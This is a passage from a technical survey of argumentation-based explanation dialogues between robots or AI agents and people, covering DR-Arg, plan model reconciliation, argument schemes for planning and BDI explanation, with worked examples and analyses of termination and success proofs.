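- The explainee refutes if possible, otherwise queries, and otherwise says "understand".
- The explainer supports if possible, otherwise refutes, and otherwise says "understand".

The explainer answers a question before raising an objection, while the explainee objects before asking anything. Both prefer arguments with fewer premises. Vasileiou and colleagues chose a fixed order for simplicity and mention strategies based on preferences or probabilities as alternatives.

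### The nine-move example

The published example uses these knowledge bases:

Explainer = {a, b, a ∧ b → c, d, d → ¬e, f, f → d}

Explainee = {e, e → ¬c, g, g ∧ a → ¬f}

The paper leaves the letters abstract, but they could describe the offline robot from earlier:

- a: the robot is on its charging base
- b: the license for the base's wired connection has expired
- c: the robot is offline
- d: the app is outdated
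- e: the app's "connected" message is correct
- f: the app's last update failed
- g: the phone installs updates automatically

The explainee wants to understand c, although their picture of the explainer entails ¬c. The dialogue runs as follows:

| Move | Party | Type | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainee | Query c | – |
| 2 | Explainer | Support c | ⟨{a, b, a ∧ b → c}, c⟩ |
| 3 | Explainee | Refute c | ⟨{e, e → ¬c}, ¬c⟩ |
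| 4 | Explainer | Refute e | ⟨{d, d → ¬e}, ¬e⟩ |
| 5 | Explainee | Query d | – |
| 6 | Explainer | Support d | ⟨{f, f → d}, d⟩ |
| 7 | Explainee | Refute f | ⟨{g, a, g ∧ a → ¬f}, ¬f⟩ |
| 8 | Explainer | Understand | – |
| 9 | Explainee | Understand | – |

In the robot version, the explainee asks why the robot is offline and hears that it is on its base and that the license has expired. They object that the app shows it as connected. The robot replies that the app is outdated and, when asked why, that its last update failed. At move 7 the explainee objects again, because they believe the phone installs updates automatically and such updates do not fail while the robot is on its base. They could not have raised this objection at the start because they did not know the robot was on its base until move 2.

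The robot responds to the last objection with "understand", which passes the turn back without answering it. The explainee then says "understand" too, which ends the dialogue. By this point the explainee has asked two questions, raised two objections and heard all seven formulas in the robot's knowledge base.

### Checking the example against the rules

Working through the example by hand shows that it does not follow the rules as written. From move 5 on, the rules call for different moves or allow shorter arguments:

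| Move | Published move | What the rules call for or allow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Query d | A refutation, such as {e} against ¬e or {e, d → ¬e} against d |
| 6 | Support d with {f, f → d} | The shorter argument {d} |
| 7 | Refute f with three premises | The shorter refutations from move 5, if still unused |
| 8 | Understand | A refutation, such as {f} against ¬f or {f, f → d, d → ¬e} against e |
| 9 | Understand | More refutations or queries |

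Several of these problems come from arguments with a single premise. The definition of an argument allows ⟨{d}, d⟩, because {d} is consistent, entails d and has no smaller subset that does. If asked why the app is outdated, the robot could reply that the app is outdated, and the preference for short arguments makes this its best answer. Either party can also respond to a denial by repeating the denied premise. At move 8, for example, the robot could repeat that the update failed.

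The queries cause a separate problem. The explainee's knowledge base does not entail a, b, f or any of the explainer's three rules, and the explainee has not asked about any of them. The explainee could therefore query these six premises at move 9, as well as the claim ¬e, so the condition for "understand" does not hold.

A builder who wants the dialogue to end at move 9 should bar one-premise arguments and make queries optional. However, the explainer's only argument for a is {a}, so barring one-premise arguments would leave it unable to answer "why a?". Parsons and colleagues' system relies on these arguments to keep the dialogue from getting stuck, because an agent that has to justify a premise can always restate it. A builder who bars them should add a reply meaning "I have no further reason for this". Arioua and Croitoru include a similar move, which lets the explainer declare that it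 cannot explain a statement.

These two changes are still not enough, because longer refutations remain possible. At move 5 the explainee can argue from e and d → ¬e that d is false: the app's message is correct, and an outdated app would not give a correct message, so the app is not outdated. At move 8 the explainer can attack e again, replacing d with the premises f and f → d. It can also use the explainee's rule g ∧ a → ¬f with a and f to argue that g is false. Both arguments have three premises, and neither has appeared before.

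The simplest remedy is to make refutations optional as well. The published exchange then becomes one legal dialogue among many. However, the order of priority would only be advice, and the explainer could ignore an objection it could answer.

A builder who wants to keep refutations compulsory can instead restrict them in two ways. A refutation must answer the argument that the other party presented in the previous turn, and it must not use any premise that an earlier refutation has targeted. With these restrictions, the ban on one-premise arguments and optional queries, the example can run exactly as published:

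- At move 5 the explainee can no longer use e, because the explainer refuted it at move 4. They have no other refutation, so they can query d.
- At move 6 the explainer's only remaining argument for d is {f, f → d}.
- At move 7 the explainee's only refutation is the published one.
- At move 8 the explainer can no longer use f, and without e and f it has no argument against g, a or g ∧ a → ¬f.
- At move 9 there is no new argument to refute, so the explainee can stop.

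The stricter rules also have a drawback. After move 4, the explainee can never use e in a refutation again, even though their objection at move 7 undermines the explainer's reason for rejecting e. This may be acceptable if the dialogue only has to show how the explainer reasons. It would not suit a dialogue also meant to find the explainer's mistakes, because there an objection should become available again once the reply to it fails.

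### The same case under other protocols

The persuasion and information-seeking versions of this disagreement use protocols that go back to Parsons and colleagues, who kept them simple enough to analyze in detail.

In the persuasion protocol, one agent asserts a claim. The other accepts it if it can, asserts the opposite if it has grounds to, and otherwise challenges the claim. The challenged agent answers with a set of premises, which the two then discuss one by one in the same way. Neither agent may repeat a move. Here the explainer would assert c and the explainee would assert ¬c. The explainer cannot accept ¬c or repeat c, so it has to challenge ¬c, and the explainee answers with the premises e and e → ¬c.

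The burden of proof is on the persuader, the agent that made the first claim. If the arguments for and against that claim are equally strong, the other agent remains unconvinced and the persuader loses. In the example, no formula ranks above another, so the explainer cannot win by having stronger premises, and it gives up in the published version. DR-Arg removes this burden, so the explainer only has to show the basis for its own view, not defeat the explainee's objections.

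In the information-seeking protocol, the seeker asks a question and receives an assertion, which they accept or challenge. A challenge brings out the premises, and the seeker can accept or challenge each of these too. Parsons and colleagues describe three attitudes a seeker might have:

- A credulous agent accepts any claim that has an argument behind it.
- A cautious agent accepts a claim unless it can build a stronger argument against it.
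- A skeptical agent accepts a claim only if there is an argument for it that withstands every attack the agent knows of.

A cautious seeker may accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, because accepting the premises does not defeat their own argument against it. Parsons and colleagues attribute this to the protocol, which never requires the seeker to state that argument, so the other agent cannot respond to it. They consider the protocol suitable for obtaining information and recommend switching to a persuasion dialogue when someone needs convincing.

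DR-Arg's refute move fills this gap. At move 3 the explainee reveals that they expected the app's message to be correct, and the explainer can then address this expectation. When the explainee objects, the explainer therefore learns something about the explainee's model, which it could not see at the start.

### When the dialogue stops

A DR-Arg dialogue ends when the explainee says "understand", which is allowed only when they can make no other move. Under the formal rules, someone who grasps the decision after move 2 therefore has to continue for as long as they can find an objection or an unfamiliar premise. *Interrogating the Black Box* uses a similar rule, in which agents make a closing move to signal that they have no more arguments.

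Exhaustion has technical advantages. Someone always has a legal move, because "understand" becomes available as soon as everything else runs out. The proof that every dialogue terminates relies on this and on the ban on repetition. Exhaustion also means a simulation needs no model of when a person would be satisfied. But the simulated dialogues described earlier reached hundreds of moves, far more than a person would tolerate. In the 2023 user study, participants could end the conversation when they chose, so the system they used departed from the formal rule.

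In 2023, Vasileiou and colleagues preferred the name "agree-to-disagree" to "agree" for the closing move, because the explainee only has to acknowledge what the explainer has said. The 2024 name, "understand", fits the purpose of the dialogue better, since "agree-to-disagree" implies that a disagreement remains. Often there is none, for example when the explainee lacked a fact.

Neither name describes the condition for making the move. A person may run out of objections and questions without understanding anything, or may understand long before running out. In the nine-move example, the explainee says "understand" right after making an objection that nobody answered, and the older name seems more accurate there. "Understand" is an even odder label when the explainer makes the move, because the explainer has not tried to understand anything and is only passing the turn.

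In Arioua and Croitoru's system, the dialogue can end when the explainee declares that they understand the topic or when the explainer admits that it cannot explain it. Explainees cannot take back a declaration that they understand an explanation. Arioua and Croitoru concede that this may be too strict, since people sometimes only think they have understood. They also forbid the explainer to explain a statement using anything the explainee has asked about but not yet understood. In DR-Arg, the same rule would prevent the explainer from supporting d with {d}.

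For a system that talks to people, it makes sense to split the closing move's two functions into separate moves. One could mean "I have nothing to add" and pass the turn. The other could let the explainee end the dialogue at any point, whether or not they say they understand. The dialogue would still succeed in DR-Arg's formal sense as long as the explainer had answered every query, because each answer contains premises that entail the queried claim.

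### A protocol for groups of experts

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents the Experts' Dialogue Game (EDG), in which all the participants decide together when to stop. The game is for specialists who have to agree on a recommendation, such as doctors discussing a diagnosis. It is an inquiry because no participant knows the answer in advance. Shaheen and colleagues based the rules on fourteen requirements drawn from fourteen medical articles about communication between experts. For example, the rules must allow requests for explanation, provide a way to resolve disagreements and give everyone an equal chance to speak.

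EDG divides DR-Arg's single query into three kinds of request. A participant asks for an explanation if they accept a statement but do not see why it is true, for a justification if they do not accept it, and for a clarification if they do not understand a term in it. EDG's rules assume that a speaker can always explain or clarify. A speaker who cannot justify a statement must retract it, which DR-Arg does not allow.

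Participants can make several moves in one turn and reply to any earlier statement. This could let them ignore questions, so EDG requires them to answer any question they receive before replying to anything else. DR-Arg's explainer behaves similarly because its strategy puts support first.

Any participant can propose to end the discussion, but everyone has to agree. Someone who refuses can reopen the discussion by pointing to the statement that still needs a response. In one example, three doctors have nearly agreed on which tests to order when two of them propose to stop. The third objects that nobody has responded to a suggestion to test for the hormone T3. A colleague asks the reason for the test, the third doctor explains it, and the colleague argues that the test is unnecessary at this stage. All three then agree to end the discussion.

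This procedure keeps a satisfied majority from cutting off someone with an open question. But it depends on people speaking up, because the game treats any unchallenged statement as agreed. Shaheen and colleagues show what can go wrong by changing one rule in the example, so that the colleague can reply with their own reasoning without first asking for the doctor's. The discussion ends sooner, but the T3 test stays on the list of agreed recommendations despite the colleague's doubts. They leave the question of whether every dialogue terminates for future work. DR-Arg settles it by giving its participants much less freedom.

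Six final-year medical students tried a web version of EDG in groups of three. Half found requests to "justify" a diagnosis aggressive and said they would not use the word with colleagues. None of the students minded about the exact differences between the three requests, as long as the listener understood that they wanted an explanation. Three wanted a way to agree in part, as in "I agree, but …". Two said taking turns helped coordinate the discussion, but others forgot ideas while they waited or felt pressure to say something when their turn came. With so few participants, the test can only point to possible problems. For DR-Arg, it suggests keeping "query" and "refute" as separate moves in the formal record but giving people gentler wording for them.

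### A protocol derived from conversations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from what people say when they explain things. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts:

| Source | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court transcripts | 145 |
| Interviews by journalists | 118 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 85 |
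| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 50 |

They used grounded theory, a method that builds a theory from data instead of testing one decided in advance. First they labeled small pieces of text, for example as a "why" question, an explanation, an acknowledgment or a counterargument. They then grouped the 17 labels into five categories: dialogue boundaries, questions, explanations, arguments and follow-up questions. Finally, they used the order and frequency of the labels to draw a diagram of states and the moves between them.

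In the resulting protocol, a dialogue begins with a question or an unprompted explanation. The explainer can ask what the question means before answering it. After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or start an argument. The argument is a smaller dialogue within the explanation, with its own moves for conceding a point, making a counterargument and explaining further. When it ends, the parties can return to the explanation, which can contain several such arguments.

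The data support letting explainees object, as DR-Arg does. Arguments occurred in every type of conversation between people except the Reddit sessions. They were almost absent from the conversations with chatbots, though the chatbots of the time may have given people little reason to argue. Explainers in the data also asked explainees what they meant and offered explanations before being asked for them, neither of which DR-Arg allows.

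The dialogues rarely ended the way formal protocols require. In every type except the Reddit sessions, the most common last move was an explanation, and the second most common was an acknowledgment from the explainer. Explainees often acknowledged earlier explanations, but they did not usually end the dialogue by saying they understood. This is partly due to the method, because Madumal and colleagues counted a dialogue as finished when someone asked about a new topic. Even so, a system that waits for the person to say "understand" may never receive it, and a new question may be the only sign that the person is satisfied with the last answer.

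Courtrooms and press interviews are also unusual places to learn how people come to understand a decision, because a judge or journalist often asks questions to test the speaker or inform an audience. So the frequencies may not apply to someone at home with a puzzling robot. In the same paper, Madumal and colleagues did test whether people follow the protocol when they believe they are talking to a software agent.

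A builder can take the order of moves from real conversations, but has to design the record of what each party has said. Madumal and colleagues left out rules for commitments because they could not see commitments in the transcripts. DR-Arg needs such rules, since the explainee can object at move 7 only because the protocol records that the explainer stated *a*.

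## Running the exchange over a robot's plan

In DR-Arg, a person objects by giving premises that conflict with the explainer's. When the decision is a plan, it is more natural to object by suggesting a better one. The robot can then work out what the person must believe about its actions. Dung and Son built their 2022 dialogue on this idea. In their dialogue, the robot starts with no model of the person and uses the replies to find out where the person's model differs from its own.

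### Proposals and replies

In each round, the robot makes a proposal and the person replies. A proposal is a pair (π, ε), where π is an optimal plan in the robot's model and ε is a set of changes to the person's model. A change can add or remove an action, a precondition, an effect, a fact about the initial state or a goal. The person checks whether any of the changes are redundant, then whether the plan can run in the changed model, and finally whether that model allows a shorter plan. The reply depends on the first problem they find:

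| Reply | What the person reports | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Changes that add something they already believe or remove something they do not | Tries the proposal without these changes and leaves them out of new ones |
| Cannot run | The step that fails and the condition it lacks, or an action they do not know | Looks for changes that would let the plan run |
| Shorter plan | A plan with fewer steps | Finds out why this plan fails in its own model and looks for changes that would show the person why |
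| Accept | No problem | Ends the dialogue |

The robot keeps a queue of proposals and always sends the one with the fewest changes, starting with a proposal that has none. After a "cannot run" or "shorter plan" reply, the robot lists the changes that could account for it. For each combination of these changes, it queues a new proposal that adds them to the changes it just proposed. Five possible changes give 31 combinations. Dung and Son call this a brute-force strategy and leave a better one for future work.

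Suppose the person says that a step cannot run because a precondition is false. If the robot's model has no such precondition, the robot proposes removing it from the person's model. If the robot's model has it, the robot looks for an earlier action in the plan that makes the condition true and proposes adding that effect to the person's model. If no earlier action does so, the robot proposes correcting the initial state.

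A shorter plan is harder to interpret because the robot can see which action fails in its own model, but not why the person thinks it would work. The person may not know about a precondition, or may be wrong about the initial state or the effects of an earlier action. The robot queues changes for all these possibilities.

### Two blocks in three rounds

In Dung and Son's main example, block a is on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot's plan has four steps: lift a off b, put a down, pick up b, and stack b on a. The person's model lacks three preconditions:

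- To stack a block, the robot must be holding it.
- To pick up a block, there must be nothing on top of it.
- To unstack one block from another, the first must actually be on the second.

The dialogue takes three rounds:

| Round | Changes the robot proposes | Person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Shorter plan: stack b on a |
| 2 | Stacking a block requires holding it | Shorter plan: pick up b, stack b on a |
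| 3 | The same, and picking up a block requires that nothing is on it | Accept |

After round 1, the robot finds that the one-step plan fails because it is not holding b. The person may not know that stacking requires this, or may think the robot is already holding b. Under the algorithm, the robot queues a correction for each possibility. In the published dialogue, it happens to try the right one first. If it had tried the other first, the person would have called the correction redundant, and the dialogue would have taken another round.

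The person accepts the plan but still believes that the robot can unstack one block from another even when the first is not on the second. This mistake does not matter here, because the shortest plan in the person's model now also has four steps. The robot therefore cannot detect the remaining difference.

A different task can reveal it. Suppose a is on b, b is on c, and the goal is to have c on b. The robot needs six steps, but the person suggests four: unstack a from c, put a down, unstack c from b, and stack c on b. The first step is impossible because a is not on c, so the robot proposes the missing precondition. The two models are then identical. A designer who wants agreement on more than one plan could run the dialogue on several tasks that use the actions in different ways.

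The same tower also shows how a "cannot run" reply works. This time the person does not know that unstacking a block clears the one below it, or that the robot's hand must be empty first. They reply that the robot cannot lift b at step 3 because b is not clear. The robot can answer by adding the missing effect. Dung and Son stop at the person's reply, but under their rules the person would next suggest a five-step plan in which the robot lifts b while still holding a, which would reveal the missing precondition.

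### Does the dialogue always succeed?

The method assumes that both parties are truthful and describe the task with the same predicates, and that communication is perfect. It also treats the person's model as an approximation of the robot's. The person can object that a change is redundant but not that it is false, whereas DR-Arg's explainee can refute what the explainer says.

Dung and Son argue that if the robot's problem has a solution, the dialogue ends with the person accepting the plan. The dialogue must end because there are finitely many possible changes and the robot does not requeue a proposal it has already tried. They only sketch the argument that it ends in acceptance. The main step is that after each "cannot run" or "shorter plan" reply, the robot can extend its last proposal with changes that the person's model needs.

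This is not always true of the published algorithms. Suppose that in the two-block problem, the person wrongly believes that putting a down knocks b off the table, so they reply that the robot cannot pick up b because b is not on the table. The robot should propose removing the false effect, but its procedure for "cannot run" replies never removes effects. Every change it can propose is redundant, so the queue runs out and the dialogue fails. The procedure for "shorter plan" replies includes the option of removing effects, and a builder could add the same option here.

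### Results on twelve problems

Dung and Son tested the method on four problems from each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. They created the person's model by damaging the robot's in six ways:

| Damage to the person's model | Changes in the explanation | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One precondition missing from every action | 2–6 | 2–5 |
| One effect missing from every action | 3–6 | 2–6 |
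| One precondition and one effect missing from two actions | 4–10 | 3–6 |
| All but one precondition and one effect missing from two actions | 4–11 | 3–7 |
| Some of the plan's actions missing | 4–41 | 1–3 |
| Altered initial state | 2–10 | 1–4 |

The round counts probably leave out the opening proposal, since one dialogue delivered nine changes in a single round. Larger explanations did not always take more rounds. Missing actions led to the largest explanations but needed at most three rounds, probably because the person can name a missing action directly. The person never held a false belief about an action's effects in these tests, so the tests could not expose the problem with "cannot run" replies.

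The explanations matched those of earlier one-shot systems, which had access to the person's model. Planning usually took most of the time because the dialogue calls the planner repeatedly. One BlocksWorld problem took 4,124 seconds, all but 4 of them spent on planning, while two one-shot systems solved it in 23 and 310 seconds. Planning took a smaller share of the time on the Rover problems with missing actions. In one of them, it took about 4 of the 66 seconds, and the one-shot system used for comparison needed 2,537.

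Programs played both the robot and the person. The simulated person always found an optimal plan and named the exact condition that made a step fail. A real person might overlook a shorter plan that their model allows and accept the robot's plan too early. The robot would then miss a difference between their models that the simulation would have revealed.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a similar exchange for tasks that combine discrete choices with continuous motion. The person may not know that a location is inaccessible, or may be wrong about how the system moves. They suggest a plan, the agent explains why it would fail, and the person updates their model and looks for another plan. The exchange ends when no plan works in their model, which suits a task that the agent has found to be impossible.

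### Asking about the parts of a plan

Dung and Son's dialogue does not let the person ask about a particular step. Argument schemes offer a way to do this. A scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, together with critical questions about the points where such an argument could fail. Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, define four schemes for plans, each of which answers one critical question:

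| User's question | Planner's answer | What the user can ask about next |
|---|---|---|
| Can this plan be a solution? | The actions lead step by step to a state where all the goals hold | An action, state or goal |
| Can this action be executed? | Its preconditions hold in the current state | A state |
| Can this state come about? | An earlier action produces it | An action |
| Can this goal be achieved? | An action leads to a state where it holds | An action or state |

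In their example, A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to put C on A. The user asks whether the plan is a solution, and the planner goes through it state by state. The user then asks whether A can be unstacked from B. The planner answers that A is on B and has nothing on top of it. The user has no more questions, so the dialogue ends.

The user can return to any earlier answer but cannot ask the same question twice about the same part of the plan, so every dialogue ends. The plan is invalid if the planner cannot answer a question, and valid if the user asks every possible question and gets an answer to each. If the user stops earlier, as in the example, the system records the explanation as acceptable, even though the user may just have lost interest. Mahesar, Hanheide and Parsons present the approach in the journal article *Argument Schemes and a Dialogue System for Explainable Planning*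 (2023).

Mahesar and Parsons treat each critical question as an attack on the planner's argument and each answer as an attack on the question. The argument for a valid plan therefore always belongs to the grounded extension. They conclude that a rational user will accept it, but they assume that such a user believes only facts in the planning model. This assumption rules out the false beliefs that model reconciliation is meant to correct. A user who thinks B is glued to C can ask whether unstacking B is possible and be told that its preconditions hold, but cannot mention the glue.

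The questions also cover only whether an action is possible, not whether it is necessary. Someone who asks the Fetch robot about tucking its arm would learn only that it can. To learn why it does, they would have to ask about the next action, moving, which requires a tucked arm. Mahesar and Parsons leave contrastive questions, such as "Why tuck first instead of just moving?", for future work.

In *Argumentation for Evaluative Explanations of PDDL Plans*, Collins uses ASPIC+ arguments and a scheme to help a person decide what to do when an action fails. In the example, two warehouse robots must deliver four packages, and one fails to pick up a package. Defeasible rules connect each action to the earlier ones it depends on, so the program can work out that the failure affects only one delivery. The scheme combines this with other information, such as whether the person can see the fault, and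 recommends whether to intervene. Experts can add common faults to the scheme without changing the planning model. Collins tested the program's speed but not its usefulness to people.

### Why did the robot do that?

People also ask about things a robot has already done, and Dennis and Oren (2022) designed a dialogue for such questions in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent acts by choosing from a library of ready-made plans. In their simplified version, each plan has an action, a priority, updates to the agent's beliefs, and a list of beliefs that must be true or false before the agent can use the plan. The agent repeatedly takes in new information from its surroundings, selects an applicable plan with the highest priority, and carries it out.

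Each party has a trace, which is a step-by-step record of what they think the agent perceived, believed and did. The dialogue starts with a question about why an action did or did not happen at a certain time. The answers then work backward from an action to the plan the agent selected, to the beliefs that led it to select that plan, and to the observation or earlier plan that produced each belief.

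In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to collect a sample. The person asks why it did not move, and the rover asks why they expected it to. The person names the plan they had in mind and the three beliefs it required: that the rover was at the waypoint, that it had a goal to reach the sampling location, and that the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but says that at time 15 it stopped believing the terrain was safe. When the person asks why, it answers that it perceived the change. The rover's question is useful because it gets the person to explain their reasoning, which DR-Arg's explainer cannot ask for.

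Dennis and Oren prove that a reply is always available and that every dialogue ends. They also argue that if the parties disagree about an action, some dialogue will lead to the cause: a different observation, an unfamiliar plan or a different view of the plans' priorities. But other dialogues can cover many points the parties already agree on. Dennis and Oren chose their two published examples from many generated dialogues because those two made intuitive sense. They therefore propose a strategy in which each party asks "why?" only about things that conflict with their own trace.

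The dialogue can find the cause of a disagreement without explaining it to the person. In the other example, a robot inspects barrels when the person expected it to inspect a wall. The dialogue ends when the person says the wall inspection had priority. The robot can now tell that they disagree about priorities, because its own library ranks the two plans equally. The person has not learned this, and the protocol has no move for telling them, although Dennis and Oren say this would be easy to do.

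The dialogue also does not update either party's beliefs. It may find only one disagreement, so the parties have to revise their beliefs and start again to find others. It assumes that both parties reason correctly from their own traces and never forget anything. As in Dung and Son's experiments, programs played both parties.

### An assistive robot that users can correct

The wheelchair-mounted robot arm of Besch and colleagues holds a much shorter dialogue. The user asks why the robot cannot do something, the robot explains, and the user can accept the explanation or dispute it. The robot has a database of objects it knows, a model of the objects it has currently located, and a list of actions with their preconditions. A language model compares the user's question with these records in a fixed order:

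1. Is the object in the database? If not, the robot says that it does not know the object. In one test, this was a toy pineapple.
2. Is the action already possible? If so, the robot tells the user.
3. Has the robot located the object? If not, it says that it cannot find it, for example when the user asks about a purple mug that is not in its model of the scene.
4. Is a precondition missing? If so, the robot names it. For example, it may have to grasp a bottle before pouring from it. If the action is on neither the available nor the blocked list, the robot says that it has not learned it.

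This procedure doesn't need a full model of the user, because the user's question shows what they expect. But the search stops at the first mismatch, so if there are two obstacles, the user may hear about only one.

If the user disputes a missing precondition, as in the earlier drawer example, the system changes the robot's model to match. If the robot cannot find an object, a model that processes images and text searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it finds no match or the new view does not help, the system adds the object anyway and asks the user to guide the arm to it. Users cannot teach the robot new kinds of objects or actions this way.

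The system therefore treats every objection as a correction to the robot's model, even when the user has misunderstood what the robot believes. This makes recovery quick, but users can be wrong. If the drawer is actually open, the robot will act on a false belief. A builder would want the system to run an additional check before it overwrites any fact that affects safety.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or constructed situations, running each three times:

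| Task | Situations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot has not located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain a missing precondition | 11 | 78.79% |
| Suggest how to recover when the robot has not located an object | 16 | 78.12% |

An image-and-text model without access to the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks. Many of the language model's errors about preconditions came from unusual names in those records. The kitchen cabinet, for example, was called "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy on the precondition task to 92.42%.

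These figures average ratings from one of the researchers and a language model. The two agreed closely, but the same language model also ran the system. In a separate pilot with the real robot, the system answered every question correctly, though the experimenters asked the questions themselves. Besch and colleagues have yet to test whether users find the explanations helpful.

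## What can be proved about the dialogue

A builder may want four guarantees. Termination means that every dialogue ends after finitely many moves, and absence of deadlock means that the party whose turn it is always has a legal move. Success, in DR-Arg, means that the explainee's knowledge base entails the queried claims after it is updated with the explainer's arguments. Soundness means that a claim upheld by a dialogue is also acceptable under a stated argumentation semantics. Vasileiou and colleagues prove the first three for DR-Arg but not soundness, and the dialogue in the nine-move example achieves success without soundness.

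### Termination and deadlock

DR-Arg's termination proof relies on finite knowledge bases and the ban on repeated moves. In steps, it works like this:

1. Every premise comes from one of the two original knowledge bases. A party may borrow premises from the other's commitment store, but those came from the same two places.
2. If the knowledge bases contain N formulas between them, there are at most 2ᴺ sets of premises. The nine-move example has 11 formulas, so it has at most 2,048 sets.
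3. The explainee can query a formula only once and cannot reuse an argument, so they have finitely many queries and refutations to make.
4. The parties alternate, and the dialogue ends when the explainee says "understand". If the explainee makes k queries and refutations before that, the dialogue has exactly 2k + 1 moves. In the example k is 4, which gives nine moves.

Dung and Son's argument that their dialogues about plans must end also relies on a finite supply of things to propose.

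Step 3 has a gap that the published proof does not address. One set of premises supports infinitely many claims, because premises that entail ¬f also entail ¬f ∧ ¬f, ¬f ∧ ¬f ∧ ¬f and so on. DR-Arg identifies an argument by its premises and claim, so a program could restate one objection in new forms forever. A builder can prevent this by treating two arguments as the same if they have the same premises and logically equivalent claims. Then there are finitely many arguments, provided the claims use only the basic statements in the two knowledge bases.

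The rule for "understand" prevents deadlock, since the move becomes legal when no other move is. A modified protocol will also avoid deadlock if a party with nothing to add can pass.

Parsons and colleagues end a dialogue when an agent cannot speak without repeating itself. They use this rule to prove that their information-seeking dialogues always terminate. A credulous seeker challenges the first answer, hears the premises and accepts. A cautious or skeptical seeker may then challenge a premise s, and the other agent answers with the argument ({s}, s), which only restates it. The seeker cannot challenge s again, so the dialogue stops, possibly without the seeker accepting anything. An earlier version of the protocol let agents ask new questions at several points, and its dialogues could go on forever.

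### How long a finite dialogue can be

A dialogue that is certain to end may still be far too long. In DR-Arg, each query receives at most one supporting argument, but refutations can greatly prolong the dialogue because the number of minimal arguments can grow exponentially with the size of the knowledge base.

Suppose the explainee thinks the robot is online because of a chain of n causes, and has read the rule for each link in two manuals. Each formula records a rule and its source, for example "manual A contains this rule, and if the router has power, the network is up". The explainee then has 2n + 1 formulas, including the fact that starts the chain. A minimal argument uses one of the two formulas for each link, so there are 2ⁿ minimal arguments against "the robot is offline". With 20 links, 41 formulas produce 1,048,576 arguments. An explainee who follows the published strategy objects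 whenever possible, so the dialogue would have more than two million moves.

The random knowledge bases in the simulations described earlier produced no such explosion, but one might occur in a realistic model where several sources confirm the same facts. Allowing only one refutation of each formula would keep dialogues short, but the explainee could not follow a weak objection with a better one.

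Arioua and Croitoru prove that their explanatory dialogues end after at most on the order of kᴰ steps if every statement has k explanations of k statements each and the longest chain of explanations has length D. In the worst case, the explainee asks about everything, always gets an answer and understands none of it. Even then, neither party's store grows larger than the explainer's stock of explanations. However, the proof does not cover the switch to an argument about an explanation, which is the part of their system closest to DR-Arg.

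### The update rule and the success theorem

According to the success theorem, every terminated DR-Arg dialogue succeeds. The result depends on how the explainee updates their knowledge base, here called KB. When they take in an argument with premises Γ, the new knowledge base is

(KB ∪ Γ) ∖ M

where M is a minimal set of the explainee's own formulas, none of them in Γ, whose removal makes the result consistent. This has the same form as the update in one-shot reconciliation. Vasileiou and colleagues apply it after the dialogue, starting with the explainer's latest argument and working back until the knowledge base entails every queried claim.

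In the proof, the explainer's knowledge base entails each queried claim, so the explainer has an argument for it. The explainer takes all its arguments from this knowledge base, and its commitment store contains the ones it has presented. Adding some or, if necessary, all of these to the explainee's knowledge base makes that knowledge base entail the claims too.

The theorem follows largely from the definition of the update, which keeps everything the explainer adds and removes any of the explainee's formulas that conflict with it. If Γ is consistent and entails φ, the updated knowledge base contains Γ and so entails φ, regardless of what the explainee believed or said. If the explainee had asked about c, heard the argument at move 2 and stopped there, the dialogue would have succeeded in the same sense. A one-shot explanation with the same three premises would also make the explainee's knowledge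 base entail c, so the theorem is no reason to prefer a dialogue.

The update rule also leaves open which beliefs the explainee gives up. After taking in the argument at move 2, the explainee has to give up either e, that the app's "connected" message is correct, or e → ¬c, that a correct message means the robot is not offline. The theorem holds either way. But an explainee who gives up the second formula will conclude that the robot is offline and that the app is right to show it as connected. To avoid this, a designer has to rank the explainee's beliefs by how readily the explainee should give up each one.

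### Repairing the proof

The published proof has a gap, because the explainer's arguments need not all come from its own knowledge base. When it refutes something, it can borrow premises from the explainee. At move 8 of the example, the rules would allow it to argue, "Even if the app's message is correct, I am offline, so a correct message does not rule that out." Formally, this is

⟨{a, b, a ∧ b → c, e}, ¬(e → ¬c)⟩

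The explainer does not believe e and uses it only for the sake of argument. At move 4 it presented d and d → ¬e, which together contradict e, so its commitment store would now be inconsistent. The update rule cannot fix this because it never removes a premise that the explainer has added. The proof's last resort, adding everything the explainer has said, therefore fails.

The theorem survives if the proof uses only arguments that the explainer can build from its own knowledge base to answer queries:

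1. The explainer's knowledge base is consistent and entails the queried claim φ. Dropping the formulas that are not needed leaves an argument for φ.
2. The explainer's strategy puts support first, so it answers the query with an argument of this kind unless it has already presented all the ones it has. Either way, its commitment store contains one.
3. Take one such argument for each queried claim, and let Γ be all their premises together. Γ is part of the explainer's knowledge base, so it is consistent.
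4. Add Γ in a single update. Because Γ is consistent, the explainee can always restore consistency by giving up formulas of their own.
5. The result contains Γ and therefore entails every queried claim.

The published theorem covers all terminated dialogues, but step 2 requires the explainer to follow its strategy. The protocol alone would let the explainer respond to a query with an objection. The explainer could not answer the query later, because a supporting argument is legal only in the turn right after the query.

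### What success means in the nine-move example

The explainee in the example queried c, that the robot is offline, and d, that the app is outdated. Working back from the latest argument, the updates are:

| Argument | Premises added | What the explainee has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Move 6 | f, f → d | Nothing |
| Move 4 | d, d → ¬e | e |
| Move 2 | a, b, a ∧ b → c | g or g ∧ a → ¬f |

The published version already removes g ∧ a → ¬f in the first row, although this isn't needed until a is added in the third. The final knowledge base entails both c and d, so the dialogue succeeds. The argument at move 4, the robot's only reply to an objection, is unnecessary because adding the premises from moves 2 and 6 would be enough.

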